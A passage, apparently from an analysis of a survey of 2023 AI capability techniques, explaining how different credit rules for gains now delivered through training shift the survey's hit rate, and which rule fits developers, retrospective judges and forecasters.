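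The same choice affects the survey's results. Among the ten techniques with a definite score, the hit rate is 40% if only clear gains count, 60% if gains that now come through training get half credit, and 80% if they get full credit. Depending on how the six unclear techniques turn out, the rate for the whole list could be anywhere from 25% to 63% with no credit for gains through training, and from 50% to 88% with full credit.

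Each rule suits a different purpose. A developer deciding what to add to a current model should use the strict rule and measure the credit on that model. Someone judging whether the ideas of 2023 pointed towards real gains should use the generous rule. A forecaster estimating an arrival rate should count a joint success once and date it to when the combination first worked. Agent loops and reinforcement learning on whole tasks would then count as one arrival for the gain they produce together, even though a list of landmarks might well include both.
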